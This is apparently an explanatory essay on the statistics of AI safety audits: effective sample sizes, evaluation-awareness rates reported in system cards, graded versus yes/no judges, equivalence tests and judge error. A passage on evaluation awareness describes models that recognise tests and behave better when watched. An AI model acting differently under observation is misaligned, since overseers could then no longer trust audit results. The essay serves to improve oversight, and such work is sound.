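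An active investigator can reduce the problem of rare harms by making them more common in the test. How much this helps depends on how well the procedure separates safe models from unsafe ones, not on how often its attacks succeed. In Kaur's example, a procedure draws out harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, so a single failed attempt is nine times as likely if the model is safe. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If the procedure instead drew out harm from safe models 85% of the time, even five failed attempts would provide less evidence than that single one.

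A long session also counts as only one trial, because each message depends on the ones before it. Since the audit runs about two sessions per scenario, its effective sample size is probably between 1,150 and 2,300.

In its summary, Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 a "slight regression" from Opus 5 in the system card for Mythos 5.1. It also called Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour "similar" to that of Opus 4.8. Showing that two models are similar requires a narrow interval around zero for the difference between them, not just an interval that includes zero.

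The system card for Mythos 5.2 contains a comparison with figures, quoted by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did. The card reports the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher:

| Model | Share scored 6 or higher |
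|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

If each share comes from 2,300 independent transcripts, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is about 4 percentage points. If the two sessions on each scenario are so alike that they count as one, the sample shrinks to 1,150 and the MDE rises to about 5.6 points. The seven-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is larger than either figure, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of scenarios. The one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too small to interpret. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of sessions, 2,300 sessions could reliably detect a fall only if the rate dropped to about 0.33% or lower.

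The result also complicates every other comparison in the audit, because a newer version that recognises tests more often, and behaves better when it does, can score better without behaving better in real use. cheema's post argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Readers often lack the numbers for even a simple calculation. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. It came from the card for Claude 2, an old model, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. That implies a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so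 the rate per response is unknown.

### Graded scores or yes/no flags

A judge that scores severity from 1 to 10 can be more informative than one that only flags harm, because mild problems are more common than severe ones. Suppose 90% of an older version's answers score 1, 6% score 3, 3% score 5 and 1% score 8. The table compares two ways of detecting an improvement that cuts severe cases from 1% to 0.5%.

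| What improves | Prompts per model, flags at 6 or higher | Prompts per model, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases fall to 4%, moderate to 2%, severe to 0.5% | 4,670 | 1,070 |
| Only severe cases fall, to 0.5% | 4,670 | 12,800 |

When severe and milder cases become rarer together, the average needs less than a quarter as many prompts as the severe-case flag. Most of that gain comes from counting the milder cases, since a yes/no flag for any score of 3 or higher would need only about 970 prompts. When only severe cases become rarer, variation in the milder ones makes the change harder to detect, and the average needs nearly three times as many prompts as the severe-case flag.

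An average can also improve while severe cases become more common. If mild cases fell from 6% to 3% and severe ones rose from 1% to 1.5%, the average would drop from 1.31 to about 1.29. A developer could use the average to look for broad changes and report severe cases separately, as long as it chose both measures before seeing the results.

Averages close to the bottom of the scale are especially hard to interpret. An average of 1.05 could mean that 5% of sessions scored 2, or that about one session in 180 scored 10. With 2,300 independent sessions per model, the MDE is about 0.02 points in the first case and 0.06 in the second. In the second case, even eliminating the harm would be hard to detect, because it would lower the average by only 0.05 points.

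The threshold can change the harm rate. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with 5.9% of harmful requests and partly complied with another 10.9%. Its harm rate is therefore 5.9% or 16.8%, depending on whether partial compliance counts.

### Showing that a change is too small to matter

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equally safe. If both show a harm rate of 1% on 520 prompts, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +1 percentage points, so the newer version could still be twice as harmful as the older one.

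An *equivalence test* assumes that two versions differ meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin on both sides of zero. A *non-inferiority test* checks only whether the newer version could be worse by more than the margin. Both tests normally use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error on each side.

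If both versions have a true harm rate of 1%, 80% power requires these numbers of prompts per model:

| Test and margin | Perfect judge |
|---|---|
| Non-inferiority, 0.5 points | 4,900 |
| Equivalence, 0.5 points | 6,780 |
| Non-inferiority, 0.25 points | 19,600 |

Showing that a change is small takes at least as much data as detecting a change of that size. The largest change that counts as small must depend on the consequences of the harm. An increase of half a percentage point may be tolerable for mildly rude replies, but across a million risky requests it would mean 5,000 more harmful answers.

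Judge errors are more dangerous in these tests because they make the versions look alike. Suppose the harm rate rises from 1% to 1.6%, more than the 0.5-point margin. A judge that misses half the harms would show a rise from 0.5% to 0.8%, or 0.3 points. With enough prompts, the developer would wrongly conclude that the newer version is no worse. To prevent this, the developer has to multiply the margin by the judge's *J*. For the judge that catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the margin becomes 0.44 points, and the non-inferiority test takes about 17,900 prompts instead of 4,900.

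A developer can check whether its test can detect a real decline by including a model known to be worse. Kaur recommends a similar control, a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. If the test can't distinguish the worse model from the current one, a finding of "no difference" between two releases means very little.

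The choice of comparison model also matters. If each release only has to be within 0.5 points of the previous one, five releases that each add 0.4 points could all pass while the harm rate rises by two points. Comparing every release with the same older version, using the same judge and policy, would reveal the total rise.
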